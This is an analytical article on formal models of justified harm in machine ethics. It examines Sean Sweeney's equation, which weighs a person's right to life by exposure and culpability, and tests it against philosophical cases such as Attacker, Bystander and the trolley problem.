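# Formal models of justified harm in machine ethics: exposure to harm and culpability

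## When harming someone is permissible, and what a machine would have to judge

Machine ethics is the attempt to make artificial systems act on moral judgements. Researchers in the field usually aim at an "artificial moral agent", which *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) describes as an AI agent that can reason about obligation and prohibition and use that reasoning to guide its actions. The philosopher James Moor calls a system with ethics encoded in it for use in decisions an "explicit ethical agent", and *ApplE* (2025) applies the term to any AI built on its own catalogue of ethical concepts. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is not clear that machine ethics is a consistent notion, since weak versions credit a machine with ethics on grounds nobody would normally accept, and strong versions may describe no existing machine. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making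 in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that there is no agreed moral theory to program. It adds that one common method, attaching numerical rewards to the outcomes of a system's acts, fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong.

Most people think it is permissible to hurt an attacker if nothing else will stop him. A formal model of justified harm is a set of rules, an algorithm or an equation that would let a machine make such judgments from a description of the situation.

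Suppose a machine has been told to do no harm, but can stop a killer only by injuring him. If only its own interventions count as harm, the instruction requires it to let the victim die. If what it lets happen also counts, both options break the instruction, which then gives no guidance. Telling the machine to obey the law helps a little more, because the law sometimes permits force in defence of oneself or others. But someone still has to judge whether the force is necessary and proportionate, and choose between the lawful options. Sean Sweeney, who proposed an equation for such choices on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote in *Developing a calculable conscience for AI* (2024) that following the law "will not be sufficient" to keep a machine from doing collateral damage.

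### Four cases

Philosophers test ideas about permissible harm on short invented cases that vary one or two features at a time. Four such cases cover most of these ideas.

In *Attacker*, you are standing in a meadow when a truck heads for you, turning whenever you turn. The driver has long hated you. You cannot outrun the truck, but you have an anti-tank gun that would destroy it and kill him.

In *Distracted Driver*, a driver accelerates out of a parking spot, too distracted to see the light turn red, while a pedestrian is crossing legally. A machine can take remote control of the car and steer it into a barrier, which will injure the driver.

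In *Falling Person*, the wind blows a woman down a well. She will crush the man at the bottom and survive the fall, unless he vaporises her with a ray gun.

In *Bystander*, a villain sets a trolley rolling towards you. You can deflect it, but only towards a bystander who cannot get out of the way in time.

*Attacker* and *Bystander* come from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who found both easy. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she held that you may fire at the truck but may not turn the trolley. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees about the truck. People disagree about *Falling Person*, which Robert Nozick devised in 1974. In this case, a villain has pushed a man off a cliff above you, and you can save yourself by deflecting him to his death. Thomson would permit this because she thought fault irrelevant when the choice is between the threatener's life and yours. According to the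 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Michael Otsuka replies that someone in free fall is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is and deserves the same protection.

Whether defensive force is permissible in Sweeney's example *Distracted Driver* depends a good deal on the details. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, compares a driver who takes his eyes off the road for a moment with one whose brakes fail despite careful maintenance. Rodin finds it plausible that defensive force is permissible against the inattentive driver. The driver with failed brakes has in effect become a passenger in a runaway vehicle, and Rodin groups him with the falling person.

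### Rights, infringement and forfeiture

Most philosophers in this literature explain such verdicts through rights. A right against harm is a claim that each person has on everyone else. Thomson (1977), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, distinguished infringing a right from violating it, and the debate still uses this distinction. Suppose a man has a right that *p*, where *p* is a statement such as "nobody punches him in the nose". Anyone who makes *p* false infringes his right, and also violates it if they act wrongly or unjustly in doing so.

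Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it with the example of a freezer. A child will die without protein, and the only source is the steak in a locked freezer on your back porch. You are away and nobody can reach you. Most people would say that I may break in but must pay for the steak and the damage. Thomson took the debt as proof that you had a right all along, which I infringed without violating.

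Another explanation of *Attacker* is that the driver has no right left to infringe, because he lost it by attacking. Philosophers call this forfeiture. It is a natural explanation, but Thomson found it surprisingly hard to make work. In her 1976 lecture, the attacker comes in a tank. The tank stalls, he climbs out to look at the engine, falls and breaks both ankles, and his victim can now get away safely. Nobody thinks the victim may still shoot him, but if he has forfeited his right to life, it is unclear why not. The reason can't be that his death would now be pointless, because a victim who was a transplant surgeon could use his organs to save five patients, and surely that would be wrong. Perhaps he regained the right once he stopped being dangerous, but then he cannot have lost it because of his bad intention, which he may still have.

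Later writers include the limit from the start. Rodin, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, holds that people lose protection only in relation to some good that harming them can achieve, such as stopping the attack. A machine applying this view would have to work out whether a person has forfeited protection at each moment and for each proposed harm, rather than store the answer once as a label.

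Another view is that the right not to be killed was never so broad, and that people have it only when they are not trying to kill someone who has no other way to survive. Thomson objected that the list of exceptions would never end. It would need entries for an attacker who is hallucinating, a baby strapped to the front of a tank and a workman on a trolley's side track. Worse, nobody can write the list without first settling when killing is permissible, which is what the right was supposed to explain. The approach still has defenders, but her complaint applies with some force to software, where a right with a list of coded exceptions is easy to write.

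### Liability and lesser evil

In a variant of *Bystander*, the trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer beside the track can divert it towards one workman. Many people who forbid the exchange of one life for one permit this diversion, although they do not think the workman has forfeited any right. The engineer has a lesser-evil justification, which means she may infringe a right the workman keeps because doing so prevents much greater harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because he keeps that right, the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin and, on the common view, somebody owes compensation for his death. Thomson, however, did not think the driver of such a trolley owed any. Some philosophers also conclude from his keeping the right that he may fight back.

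Killing the man in the truck, by contrast, saves one life and ends another, so numbers cannot justify it. Yet he has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to defend himself against you. He is liable to defensive harm, meaning that someone who inflicts a proportionate harm on him to avert the threat does not wrong him. Ferzan observes in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* that theorists speak of liability but rely on the principle of forfeiture. Theorists disagree about whether liability requires fault, only responsibility for the threat, or only causing it.

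Rodin shows that the two justifications, liability and lesser evil, also treat numbers differently. Liability compares one attacker at a time with the person attacked, so if fifty villains attack one victim, each of them is liable. A villain's liability is also unaffected if he is a surgeon on whom five other lives depend. Lesser-evil reasoning counts all the lives at stake. A program that always summed the deaths on each side would therefore misjudge the case of the fifty villains, but a program has to sum them to judge the trolley case correctly. Liability does not always settle whether killing is permissible. Rodin considers a case in which 500 soldiers are guarding ten innocent prisoners. He thinks each soldier may well be liable, but that killing all 500 is still wrong because it is not the lesser evil.

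Killing someone can be permissible because it justifiably infringes their right not to be killed, or because they have no such right in the circumstances. Thomson gave both explanations at different times. In 1976 she held that you may kill an innocent person who threatens your life but must pay compensation, since you infringe a right. By 1991 she still thought the killing permissible, but held that a woman about to fall on a man and kill him has no right against being killed, because she has no right to kill him. A model that returns only "permitted" or "forbidden" does not distinguish between these explanations.

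Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, argue that people may give their own lives extra weight, a justification that does not depend on liability or the lesser evil. This would let the man in the well fire, and would let the falling woman fire back. It is of little help to a machine engaged in third-party defence, where the defender is not under attack, because only the person in danger, and perhaps those close to them, may give that person's life extra weight. On this view, a stranger might have to refrain from using the ray gun.

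### Necessity and proportionality

The necessity condition requires a defender to compare the available ways of averting a threat and use only the one that ranks best. Thomson wrote that if you could stop an oncoming truck by waving your gun and shouting a warning, you ought to do that, whether or not the driver is a villain.

Ranking the options by harm alone does not quite work. Suppose a victim can save his own life either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off it himself and breaking his arm. The broken leg is the worse injury, yet it seems permissible for him to push. One influential answer discounts harm to the liable person, so that the attacker's broken leg counts for less than the victim's broken arm.

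The philosopher Peter Vallentyne has written the condition out in nearly the form a program would need. In a draft paper, *Defense of Self and Others against Culpable Rights-Violators*, he holds that a defensive act is necessary if the agent has no alternative that

- reduces the harm to the agent at least as much,
- infringes the rights of nobody other than the target,
- is no worse for the agent, and
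- is better for the target.

Jumping off the ledge is worse for the agent, so pushing passes the test. Taken literally, breaking the attacker's leg to avoid a bruise would also pass, because the bruise is worse for the agent. Any restraint would have to come from Vallentyne's separate proportionality condition. The discounting approach, by contrast, could require the agent to accept the bruise.

Whether a harm is necessary also depends on how likely each option is to work. If killing the attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance, killing him plausibly counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance, killing him may not be necessary. An option counts as an alternative only if the defender can see it and carry it out, so an expert karate chop is not an alternative for someone who does not know karate.

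The comparison may have to include ways of saving other people. Suppose two trolleys are each heading for a different five people, and there is time to divert only one. The first can be diverted only towards a workman, while the second can be diverted onto an empty track. Diverting the first seems wrong, even though it is the only way to save the five people in its path, because diverting the second would save just as many without harming the workman. A machine that compared only the ways of saving the first five would miss this.

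Proportionality is a separate limit from necessity. A woman who can avoid a slap only by killing her assailant with a flamethrower must take the slap, because killing him would be disproportionate even though it is necessary to avoid the slap. How much harm is proportionate depends on who suffers it. Suppose a defender's grenade will hit both his attacker and a passer-by. What McMahan calls narrow proportionality applies to the attacker, and it can allow more harm than the attacker threatened. Wide proportionality applies to the passer-by, and it requires the good achieved to considerably exceed the harm.

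### The phrase "justified rights violation"

This phrase contradicts itself on Thomson's definitions, because to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly, and a justified act is not wrong. It also contradicts itself on Vallentyne's definitions, which draw more distinctions. He calls any crossing of a right without the holder's consent an intrusion. Suitable self-defence is a just intrusion and wrongs nobody. An unjust intrusion is an infringement, which may still be permissible if, for example, it saves a million lives. An infringement is a violation only when there is no such overriding reason for it.

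Sweeney uses "violation" more loosely. He gives each "right to life violation" a weight and has the machine choose the option with the lowest total, so the machine will sometimes choose what he calls a violation. This is consistent if "violation" means any act against a right, permissible or not, which is roughly what the philosophers mean by "infringement". But a weight alone does not record whether an act infringes a right. On the standard account, killing a liable attacker infringes no right, while diverting the trolley infringes the workman's.

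One critic of the standard account, a philosopher interviewed in 3:16 AM's *On Permissible Killing*, calls it the "infringement model" and thinks the debate built on it has reached a dead end.

### What a model has to take in

Rodin lists fourteen factors that bear on liability, eight about the person who threatens and six about the person who defends. Grouped by question, and with the number of victims added for cases like the trolley, they come to roughly this:

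| Question | What the machine would need to know |
|---|---|
| Who is threatened? | How many people; whether anyone owes them special care; whether the defender provoked the threat |
| By how much? | The size of the harm and its probability |
| By whom? | How close each person stands to the harm, in time and in the chain of causes |
| With what fault? | Responsibility, intention, and any justification or excuse |
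| What does each option do? | The harm it inflicts and on whom; its chance of working; whether the harm is intended; whether the machine causes it or allows it |

These factors cannot simply be added together, because some of them are necessary conditions. For Rodin, a person is liable only if they bear some responsibility for the threat and the threat would transgress a right. Liability does not require a threatened harm of any particular size. For example, a client may inflict some harm on a financial agent to stop a trade the client has forbidden, even if the trade would make the client money. A lesser-evil justification, by contrast, requires a threatened harm of some size and probability. Rodin does not assign weights to the factors. He says that those on the threatening side must exceed those on the defending side "in the relevant way", and anyone writing an equation would have to specify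 what that way is.

The machine will also have to answer these questions from evidence, whereas much of the philosophy takes the facts as given. In one of McMahan's cases, a homeowner has heard on the news that a murderer is loose. The murderer's identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she mistakes him for the murderer and takes aim. A machine guarding the house would have to decide from the same news report and the same face.

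Sweeney's equation starts from two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The first measures how far a person is already in the path of the harm, and the second measures how far that is their own doing. Rodin's list does not include the first.

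## An equation for the weight of a right to life

From exposure and culpability, Sweeney calculates how wrong it would be to kill a particular person:

weight = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here h is the person's exposure, meaning how far he is already in the path of the harm, and c is his culpability for being there. Sweeney measures the result in units he calls conscience weight, where letting one typical person die weighs 1. If someone has a weight of 100, killing him is as bad as letting a hundred typical people die.

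Conscience weight is supposed to be proportional to the pain that someone with an "ideal" conscience should feel about an act or a failure to act. A machine would presumably feel nothing, but Sweeney wants it to act as if it felt that pain, partly because people are unlikely to trust a machine that doesn't respect their rights the way a decent person would.

### Where the equation comes from

The equation is part of a project that Sweeney had begun publishing by January 2024, starting with an outline of an "ethics calculator" on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI safety. The calculator would list everything of value that a decision destroys or creates, such as lives, pain and property, weight each item, and pick the decision with the best total. Sweeney chose the weights by intuition and tried them on a few idealised dilemmas. One commenter guessed that a decent calculator of human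 values would take up terabytes, and suggested checking the weights against the damages that civil courts award for various harms. Sweeney replied that he had so far looked only at criminal sentences and did not expect his first version to match civil damages particularly well. He also put some code online, but said in *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to* that some of its equations were placeholders and that nobody should trust its outputs.

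The equation first appeared in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the utilitarian theory behind the calculator. At that stage it measured lost value. The figure of 1,000,000 was a tentative allowance for the effects of a rights violation on other people, who become afraid and spend effort protecting themselves.

In a later post on a "conscience calculator", Sweeney proposed that the machine minimise breaches of conscience rather than maximise value. He had noticed that a value-maximising machine would torture one person if doing so brought enough happy people into existence, which went against his conscience. He listed several dozen possible breaches in two main tiers, with lexical priority between them, so that no number of thefts could outweigh a murder.

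An anonymous commenter objected that an AI able to follow such a list could equally follow a single instruction to do what its makers would endorse after long reflection. Sweeney answered that a weaker program could handle the list by estimating the quantities in the formulas and approving or rejecting each of a stronger system's plans. He left others to work out how to make the stronger system obey. That is a large omission, but it is a separate problem from whether the formulas are any good.

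In December 2024 he returned to the equation, keeping the formula but relabelling its result as conscience weight and adding a scale of blameworthiness. He also said that the constants should no longer depend on how well a society respects rights, because a murder should weigh just as heavily on the murderer however many other murderers there are. This is a plausible claim about conscience, but it undercuts the original case for the number. The figure of a million was an estimate of how much a killing damages society, and there is no obvious reason why the same figure should measure how guilty the killer should feel.

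All of this is unrefereed forum writing. On LessWrong, where he posts as sweenesm, Sweeney describes himself as a ceramic engineering researcher by training who has been interested in ethics for several years. He has said that he does the work unpaid and independently, and that the lack of upvotes suggests little interest in it. In early 2025 he was still arguing in comments that people underrate the idea of an artificial conscience, but his list of forum posts as of April 2026 includes no sequel to the equation. The December post deferred several things to future posts, including a way of measuring responsibility and a definition of "last resort", and these do not seem to have appeared.

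### How the weight falls

| Exposure (h) | Culpability for exposure (c) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | about 90,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | about 9,850 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | about 950 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The denominator is 1 when the exposure h is 0, about 2 when h is 0.0001, about 11 when h is 0.001, and 10,000 when h is 1. So an exposure of 0.0001 roughly halves the weight, and an exposure of 0.001 removes about nine tenths of it.

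Sweeney assigns 0.001 to someone whom another person could put in harm's way only with significant difficulty. Measured in deaths, then, the gap between a person whom the danger cannot reach at all and a person whom it could just conceivably reach is about 909,000. The gap between the second person and someone about to be crushed is only about 91,000. (As ratios the order is reversed: an elevenfold fall, then a fall of at least nine hundredfold.)

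A machine would therefore have to estimate exposure very precisely for people who are almost safe. If it mistakes an exposure of 0.0001 for one of 0.001, the weight falls by more than four fifths. If it mistakes 0.5 for 0.6, with culpability at 0.5, the weight falls only from 150 to about 117.

Culpability works quite differently. It appears in the equation only when multiplied by exposure, so it can remove at most the fraction h of the weight. When h is 0.001, raising c from 0 all the way to 1 takes the weight from about 90,917 to about 90,826. When h is 1, the same change takes it from 100 to nothing. For exposures above about 0.01, the equation is close to

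weight ≈ 100 × (1/h − c)

so that exposure sets the size of the weight and culpability subtracts something between 0 and 100. Suppose two people are standing near a railway line with an exposure of 0.1. A crowd pushed one of them there, and the other climbed a fence for a dare. Their weights are about 999 and 900. Many people would think that the way each of them got there matters more than that, or else that it doesn't matter at all. Only when someone is almost certain to suffer the harm does culpability make much difference.

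### The decision rule

The machine lists its options and adds up the conscience weight of each. It chooses an option with a total of zero if there is one, and otherwise the option with the lowest total. Since no weight is negative, this is the same as always choosing the lowest total.

Sweeney means the total to include every breach on his list, from lying to wasting resources. But so far he has given formulas only for violating rights, so his examples compare these violations with letting people die or get hurt. Under his formulas, a machine that is a bystander may kill someone to save *n* people only if the weight of that person's right to life is less than *n*.

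The equation comes close to an absolute ban on killing people who have attacked nobody. The weight of their right to life is lowest when h is 1, where it equals 100 × (1 − c). So a machine could divert a trolley from five people onto one workman only if the workman's culpability was above 0.95, however exposed he was. Sweeney agrees with Thomson's later view that a bystander, at least, may not divert the trolley, though many people think the diversion is permissible. He adds that turning the trolley would encourage people to take risks in groups and rely on their numbers for protection.

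The ban is harder to defend when the person is going to die anyway. Suppose six people will drown in a flooding cave unless the machine blasts an opening, and the blast will kill one of them, who has not consented. His exposure is 1, and say his culpability is 0.5. Killing him weighs 50 and letting all six drown weighs 6, so the machine does not set off the blast. It would do so only if more than fifty people were in the cave. Sweeney included exposure so that people already in the path of a harm would weigh less than people outside it. The man in the cave does weigh less, but not by enough to change what the machine does.

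### The attacker who stands safely aside

Suppose the villain who set the trolley rolling in *Bystander* is steering it by remote control from a hillside, where he is in no danger from it, and the machine can stop the trolley only by killing him. In his worked tables, Sweeney gives a would-be attacker an actual exposure of 0.001 and a culpability of 0.5, which would make the villain's weight about 90,900. The machine should then let him kill ninety thousand people rather than kill him.

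Small changes to the constants would not fix this, because neither input measures whether an attacker is endangering others. Culpability, in the equation, is a person's share of responsibility for being in harm's way *himself*. The machine can kill the attacker to save a single victim only if his weight is below 1, which requires both his exposure to harm (h) and his culpability (c) to be above 0.99. An attacker has no particular reason to meet both conditions, and a prudent one will keep his own exposure low.

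Sweeney therefore sets the attacker's values by stipulation. In the first version, he gave anyone who deliberately endangered others an exposure of 1 and a culpability of 0.99. This produces a weight of exactly 1, the same as letting one victim die, so under the later decision rule a machine with these values would have been indifferent between killing a murderer and letting him kill. In December 2024 Sweeney raised the stipulated culpability to 0.9999 for an attacker acting on the spur of the moment and 0.99999 for one who planned the attack, which makes both weights small enough to avoid this tie.

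Sweeney stops short of 1 because he reserves that value for people who are trying to kill themselves. Their right to life gets a weight of zero, so the machine will sacrifice them before people who want to live. Strangely, a machine forced to kill either a would-be murderer or a suicidal person would therefore kill the suicidal person, who has threatened nobody and may not have agreed to die for anyone else's sake. This is also hard to reconcile with Sweeney's earlier definition, on which killing someone violates their right to life unless they freely agreed to it while in their "right mind". He lists depression among the conditions that can prevent such agreement.

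There's nothing wrong in principle with adding blameworthiness as a third input, and any plausible model would need something like it. But it changes what kind of model this is. Sweeney has the machine calculate a person's weight from his actual exposure and culpability, calculate it again from minimum values assigned to his level of blameworthiness, and use whichever result is lower:

weight used = the smaller of (the weight from his actual h and c) and (the cap for his level of blameworthiness)

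Sweeney chose the h and c for each level by asking himself how many blameless people he would let die before killing someone that guilty, so the values don't describe any actual person's position. One of them, 0.0008998, looks as if it was worked out backwards to give a round result. A simple list of caps would do the same job. When the machine decides whether to kill a typical attacker, it is therefore looking up an entry in a table, and the attacker's actual exposure and culpability have little effect on the decision.

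The cap applies only to the situation that the attacker helped create. If a foreign country bombs his city after he ties you to a railway track, killing him in the bombing is still murder. He also regains his full right to life as soon as he credibly shows that he has given up.

These limits help with the case of Thomson's attacker, who climbs out of his stalled tank and breaks both ankles. He may still want his victim dead, so perhaps his cap still applies. But the victim can walk away, which has no weight, while shooting the attacker has at least a little, so the machine lets the attacker live. The decision rule therefore covers a good part of the necessity condition without a separate rule. The machine also would not kill him for his organs, because he did not create the patients' illnesses and so his full weight applies in that case. Both results are rather hard to derive from a theory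 of forfeiture.

### Eight levels of blameworthiness

| Level | Roughly what it covers | Minimum h and c | Cap on weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No negligence; followed all expert safety advice, but a freak event happened | none | none |
| 1 | Unaware of risks that are difficult to know about | none | none |
| 2 | Unaware of risks that are not too difficult to know about | none | none |
| 3 | Unaware of obvious risks or established safety procedures; poor planning; misplaced trust | none | none |
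| 4 | Ignored rules he knew; used poorly maintained equipment; executed badly for lack of practice or checking | 0.0008998 and 0.3 | about 100,000 |
| 5 | Highly distracted; severely impaired by drugs or lack of sleep; reckless about life and safety | 0.99 and 0.98 | about 3 |
| 6 | Bad intent in the moment | 1 and 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 7 | Premeditated bad intent | 1 and 0.99999 | 0.001 |

The first five levels make practically no difference. Sweeney assumes that anyone who could be put in harm's way has an exposure of at least 0.001. Such a person's right to life weighs at most about 90,900, which is below the cap for level 4, so a driver at level 4 keeps the same rights as one at level 0.

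The weights at levels 6 and 7 differ by a factor of ten. This doesn't affect the decision about a lone attacker who is certain to kill someone, since both weights are far below 1, but it matters when the risk to the victim is small or when there are many attackers. To save one person, the machine would kill up to 99 attackers who acted on the spur of the moment, or up to 999 who had planned the attack.

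So the model gives the usual verdict on the fifty villains who attack one victim, because the villains' combined weight is at most 0.5. It does less well with Rodin's 500 soldiers guarding ten prisoners. If the prisoners will otherwise die and the machine puts the soldiers at level 6, the soldiers' combined weight is 5 and the prisoners' is 10, so the machine kills all 500. Rodin thought this would be wrong even if each soldier was liable. Sweeney's earlier list of breaches would have been more permissive still. It put killing in self-defence in the lower tier and letting someone die in front of you in the upper tier, at least when saving them would require little sacrifice, so no number of dead attackers could have outweighed one victim.

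The cap falls most sharply between levels 4 and 5, from about 100,000 to about 3, a factor of roughly 33,000. This is strange because both levels describe carelessness, and one would expect the largest drop to come where people start trying to hurt someone. Between gross negligence and bad intent, the cap falls by a factor of only 300. Sweeney often distinguishes levels 4 and 5 by just an adverb. For example, using "improper or poorly maintained equipment" is level 4, and using "egregiously" improper or poorly maintained equipment is level 5.

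In the earlier utilitarian post, Sweeney gave the example of a trolley driver who did not inspect his brakes, which then failed for lack of maintenance. Sweeney said this negligence should leave the driver with the rights of a person fully in harm's way and highly culpable, which would put his weight somewhere below 100. On the later scale, the driver appears to be at level 4 and to keep nearly all his rights, unless his neglect was egregious.

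A driver who sees a red light and knowingly drives through it is at level 4, for ignoring a rule he knows, while a driver too distracted to see the light is at level 5. Perhaps the first driver also shows a reckless disregard for life, which would move him up to level 5. If not, his right to life weighs about 30,000 times as much as the second driver's, although most people would probably blame the first driver more.

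A model could avoid this by adding intermediate caps of, say, 10,000, 1,000 and 100. Sweeney calls his values preliminary, and the equation allows this change. But someone would then have to decide which sort of carelessness sets the cap at 1,000 deaths, and it's not clear that anyone has intuitions that precise.

### The distracted driver

Sweeney illustrates the model with *Distracted Driver*, in which a machine must either let a car hit a pedestrian or steer it into a barrier and injure the driver.

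The driver's actual exposure is low, so his weight would ordinarily be about 90,900. But being highly distracted puts him at level 5, where the minimum values are h = 0.99 and c = 0.98:

weight = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9702) / (1 + 9,899.01) ≈ 3.01

Letting the pedestrian be hit weighs 1. Since this is less than the cap of 3.01, the machine does nothing and the car hits the pedestrian. With four blameless pedestrians on the crossing, letting them be hit weighs 4, so the machine steers the car into the barrier. With three, it should do nothing, because 3 is just below the cap. If Sweeney had stipulated a culpability of 0.981 instead of 0.98, the cap would have been about 2.91 and the machine would have saved all three.

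Sweeney uses the weight of a right to *life* here, although the harms in the example are injuries. This makes no difference if the driver and the pedestrian would be hurt equally badly, because the severity cancels out. But a driver with a seat belt and an airbag will often be hurt less badly than someone on foot. Sweeney's separate equation for injuries multiplies the weight by the severity of the injury. Under that equation, the machine should protect even a single pedestrian if the driver's injury would be less than about a third as severe as hers. So the verdict that the machine should let her be hit depends on an assumption about injuries that is probably false in many real collisions.

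The dependence on numbers is a more basic difficulty. On the standard account of liability, the driver is either liable to be harmed for the pedestrian's sake or not, however many other pedestrians are at risk. Rodin finds defensive force against an inattentive driver plausible with only one potential victim. If the driver isn't liable, harming him needs a lesser-evil justification, and the good achieved must considerably exceed the harm. Sweeney's answer resembles a lesser-evil justification with a much lower threshold, since the driver's negligence reduces the number of victims required from about 90,900 to four. This compromise may appeal to people who find liability too all-or-nothing, but it makes the pedestrian's protection from a negligent driver depend on how many other people are crossing with her.

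The verdict also depends on the machine being a bystander. Sweeney suggests that a trolley driver, unlike a bystander, might violate the rights of the five people on the main track by failing to turn the trolley. If the same is true of a car's control system, hitting the pedestrian would count as killing her rather than letting her die. Her exposure is 1, so with no culpability her right to life would weigh 100, against 3.01 for the driver's, and the control system should choose the barrier even if she were the only person saved.

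Sweeney makes a further exception for people defending themselves. He accepts that some would feel justified in killing a grossly negligent person as a last resort to save their own lives, and he thinks they should be free, within reasonable limits, to set their own standard. He extends this freedom to an AI that belongs to the person in danger. The pedestrian's own machine could therefore steer the car into the barrier even if an identical machine watching the same crossing, but belonging to a stranger, would not.

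## What it means to be in harm's way

Sweeney assigns an exposure of 1 to anyone who will suffer a harm unless somebody intervenes. This includes the pedestrian in *Distracted Driver*, whom the car will otherwise hit, and a person sitting at home with a meteorite heading for the roof.

For people who are not in that position, Sweeney asks whether they are "blocking the safety exit". He doesn't define this precisely, but says that such people help to create the dilemma. A man standing in a crowd's only escape route would presumably qualify. Everyone else gets a value that depends on how easily somebody could put them in the path of the danger. His examples come from *Footbridge*, in which a trolley heading for five people will pass under a bridge, and the only way to stop it is to drop a heavy man from the bridge onto the track.

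| Putting the man in harm's way | Sweeney's example |
|---|---|
| Easy | Pressing a button that opens an obvious trap door under him, or tipping him over the edge while he leans out off balance |
| Limited difficulty | Pushing him 20 feet to the edge and over while he resists |
| Significant difficulty (h = 0.001) | Luring him onto a camouflaged catapult a quarter of a mile away and launching him exactly onto the track |

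The man on the bridge is in danger only from someone thinking of using him to stop the trolley. So when exposure is below 1, it mostly measures how easily someone else could bring a person and the hazard together, rather than how close the person is to the hazard. Sweeney's reason is that people's rights should depend on how much they ought to expect to have to guard against others putting them in harm's way.

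That is awkward when the someone else is a machine. A robot might throw a man 20 feet as easily as a person presses a button, and his right to life would then weigh less against the robot than against a human. Sweeney could avoid this by measuring ease for a typical human. It would be harder to stop the machine from changing a person's exposure. Suppose it invites a man standing well back from the edge to come and look at the view, and this raises his exposure from 0.001 to 0.1. The weight of his right to life falls from about 90,900 to about 950, so the machine may now push him to save a thousand people, which it could not do before. The model needs a rule against reducing the weight of people's rights by moving them first, and Sweeney doesn't give one.

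This also counts some responsibility twice. Sweeney describes the ease of putting people in harm's way as a measure of the risk they have exposed themselves to and are therefore responsible for. But culpability, the other input, is supposed to cover responsibility for being in harm's way. Leaning over the rail would lower the weight given to a man once through h and again through c.

### The trolley and the footbridge

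When a trolley is heading for five people, a machine that is only a bystander compares the weight of letting them die, which is 5, with the weight of the right to life of the workman on the side track. It makes no difference how the five got there, even if they lay down on the track for a bet, because their exposure and culpability enter the equation only if the machine would be killing them.

The workman arguably blocks the safety exit, since the trolley could run onto an empty track if he weren't there, while the man on the bridge blocks nothing. So the workman should have the higher exposure and the lower weight, but the difference is too small to matter when five lives are at stake. If both men have a culpability of 0.5, neither weight can fall below 50. If the man on the bridge has an exposure of 0.001, the machine may kill him only if doing so saves more than about 90,900 people.

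*Trolley problem* (2020) reports that most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. Sweeney's model also treats pulling the switch as less bad, but it forbids both acts. A common explanation for the difference is that someone who pulls the switch does not intend to harm the workman, whose death is a side effect, while someone who pushes the man is using him to stop the trolley. The model's ranking has a different basis, because its equation does not include the machine's intentions.

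People do seem to notice whether a victim was already in danger. One item in *Moral Stories*, a collection of dilemmas with people's answers, describes six people trapped in a burning building behind a blocked exit. An injured person is about to crawl out through a small hole, and the six can escape only by using that person to break through the debris. Of 25 people asked, 72% said no to doing this. One of the factors the collection uses to label its stories, "evitability", seems close to exposure. This story is labelled "avoidable", presumably because the injured person would otherwise have got out. Sweeney's machine would also reject using the injured person, but it would do so whatever the victim's exposure, unless the victim was almost entirely culpable. So its match with the majority answer is not much evidence for his scale.

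Thomson's 2008 argument against turning the trolley doesn't rely on exposure to harm. She imagined a bystander who has a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. He may not turn it onto the workman instead, because people who want to do a good deed must make the sacrifice themselves if they can. But he isn't required to die for five strangers, so he may let the trolley run on. If he loses the third option, turning the trolley would still force the workman to make a sacrifice that the bystander isn't required to make himself. This argument is hard to apply to a machine, which has no life to give up. Sweeney treats damage to an AI as a loss of property, and few people would sympathize with a machine that refused to accept that loss to save five lives.

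A rule that forbids the diversion when five lives are at stake can still permit it when more are. *The Distributive Exemption*, a comment in a law review, holds that rights clearly must give way in catastrophic cases, such as stopping a terrorist from launching nuclear missiles. A threshold of 90,900 for killing an uninvolved person fits that view reasonably well. But the threshold in Sweeney's model falls as the victim's exposure rises, and for an innocent person fully in harm's way it is only 100. Most people who think rights give way in catastrophes have in mind something larger than 100 deaths, which is the scale of a bad train crash.

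The equation gives a stranger result for the trolley's driver, who is supposed to be free to turn because carrying on might count as killing the five. If it does, the five have an exposure of 1. If everyone's culpability is 0.5, their rights weigh 50 each, or 250 in total. The driver may turn only if the workman's right weighs less than that, which requires the workman's exposure to be above about a third. If the workman's exposure is 0.001, the driver would have to keep going unless there were more than about 1,800 people in front of him, because the equation gives less weight to the rights of people who are already exposed to harm.

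### Bearing one's own bad luck

Sweeney defends this discount mainly with an argument about luck. He thinks the responsible thing for people in danger is to accept their bad luck. They may try to save themselves, but not by shifting much of their misfortune onto others. He concludes that people's rights should change significantly with how close they are to harm, even if they got there mostly by chance.

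The claim that you may not pass your bad luck on to others is plausible, and it explains why you may not deflect the trolley in *Bystander*, but it doesn't support the conclusion. You may not save yourself at the bystander's expense because the bystander has a right not to be killed, however strong your own right is. Sweeney's equation would also forbid it, even without a discount for exposure, because killing a person outside the danger weighs so much more than letting one die. The discount matters when a machine is considering whether to kill the *exposed* person, and in that case the argument from luck seems to count against the discount.

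Suppose a flood sweeps a woman off a path she had every reason to think was safe. Her culpability is 0, but her exposure rises from 0 to 1, so the weight of her right to life falls from 1,000,000 to 100. She has lost 99.99% of it through bad luck alone. Downstream, 101 people are clinging to a bridge, and the machine can save them by opening a sluice that will kill her. Sweeney's machine opens it, which shifts the bad luck of those 101 people onto a woman who was unlucky too. If she had still been safe on the path, the machine would have opened the sluice only to save more than a million people.

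The argument that she was going to drown anyway, and so had little left to lose, seems to me a better case for a discount than the one about luck, but it doesn't fit Sweeney's definition. Suppose a lifeguard is a few strokes away. The woman will very probably live, but her exposure is still 1 because she will drown unless someone intervenes.

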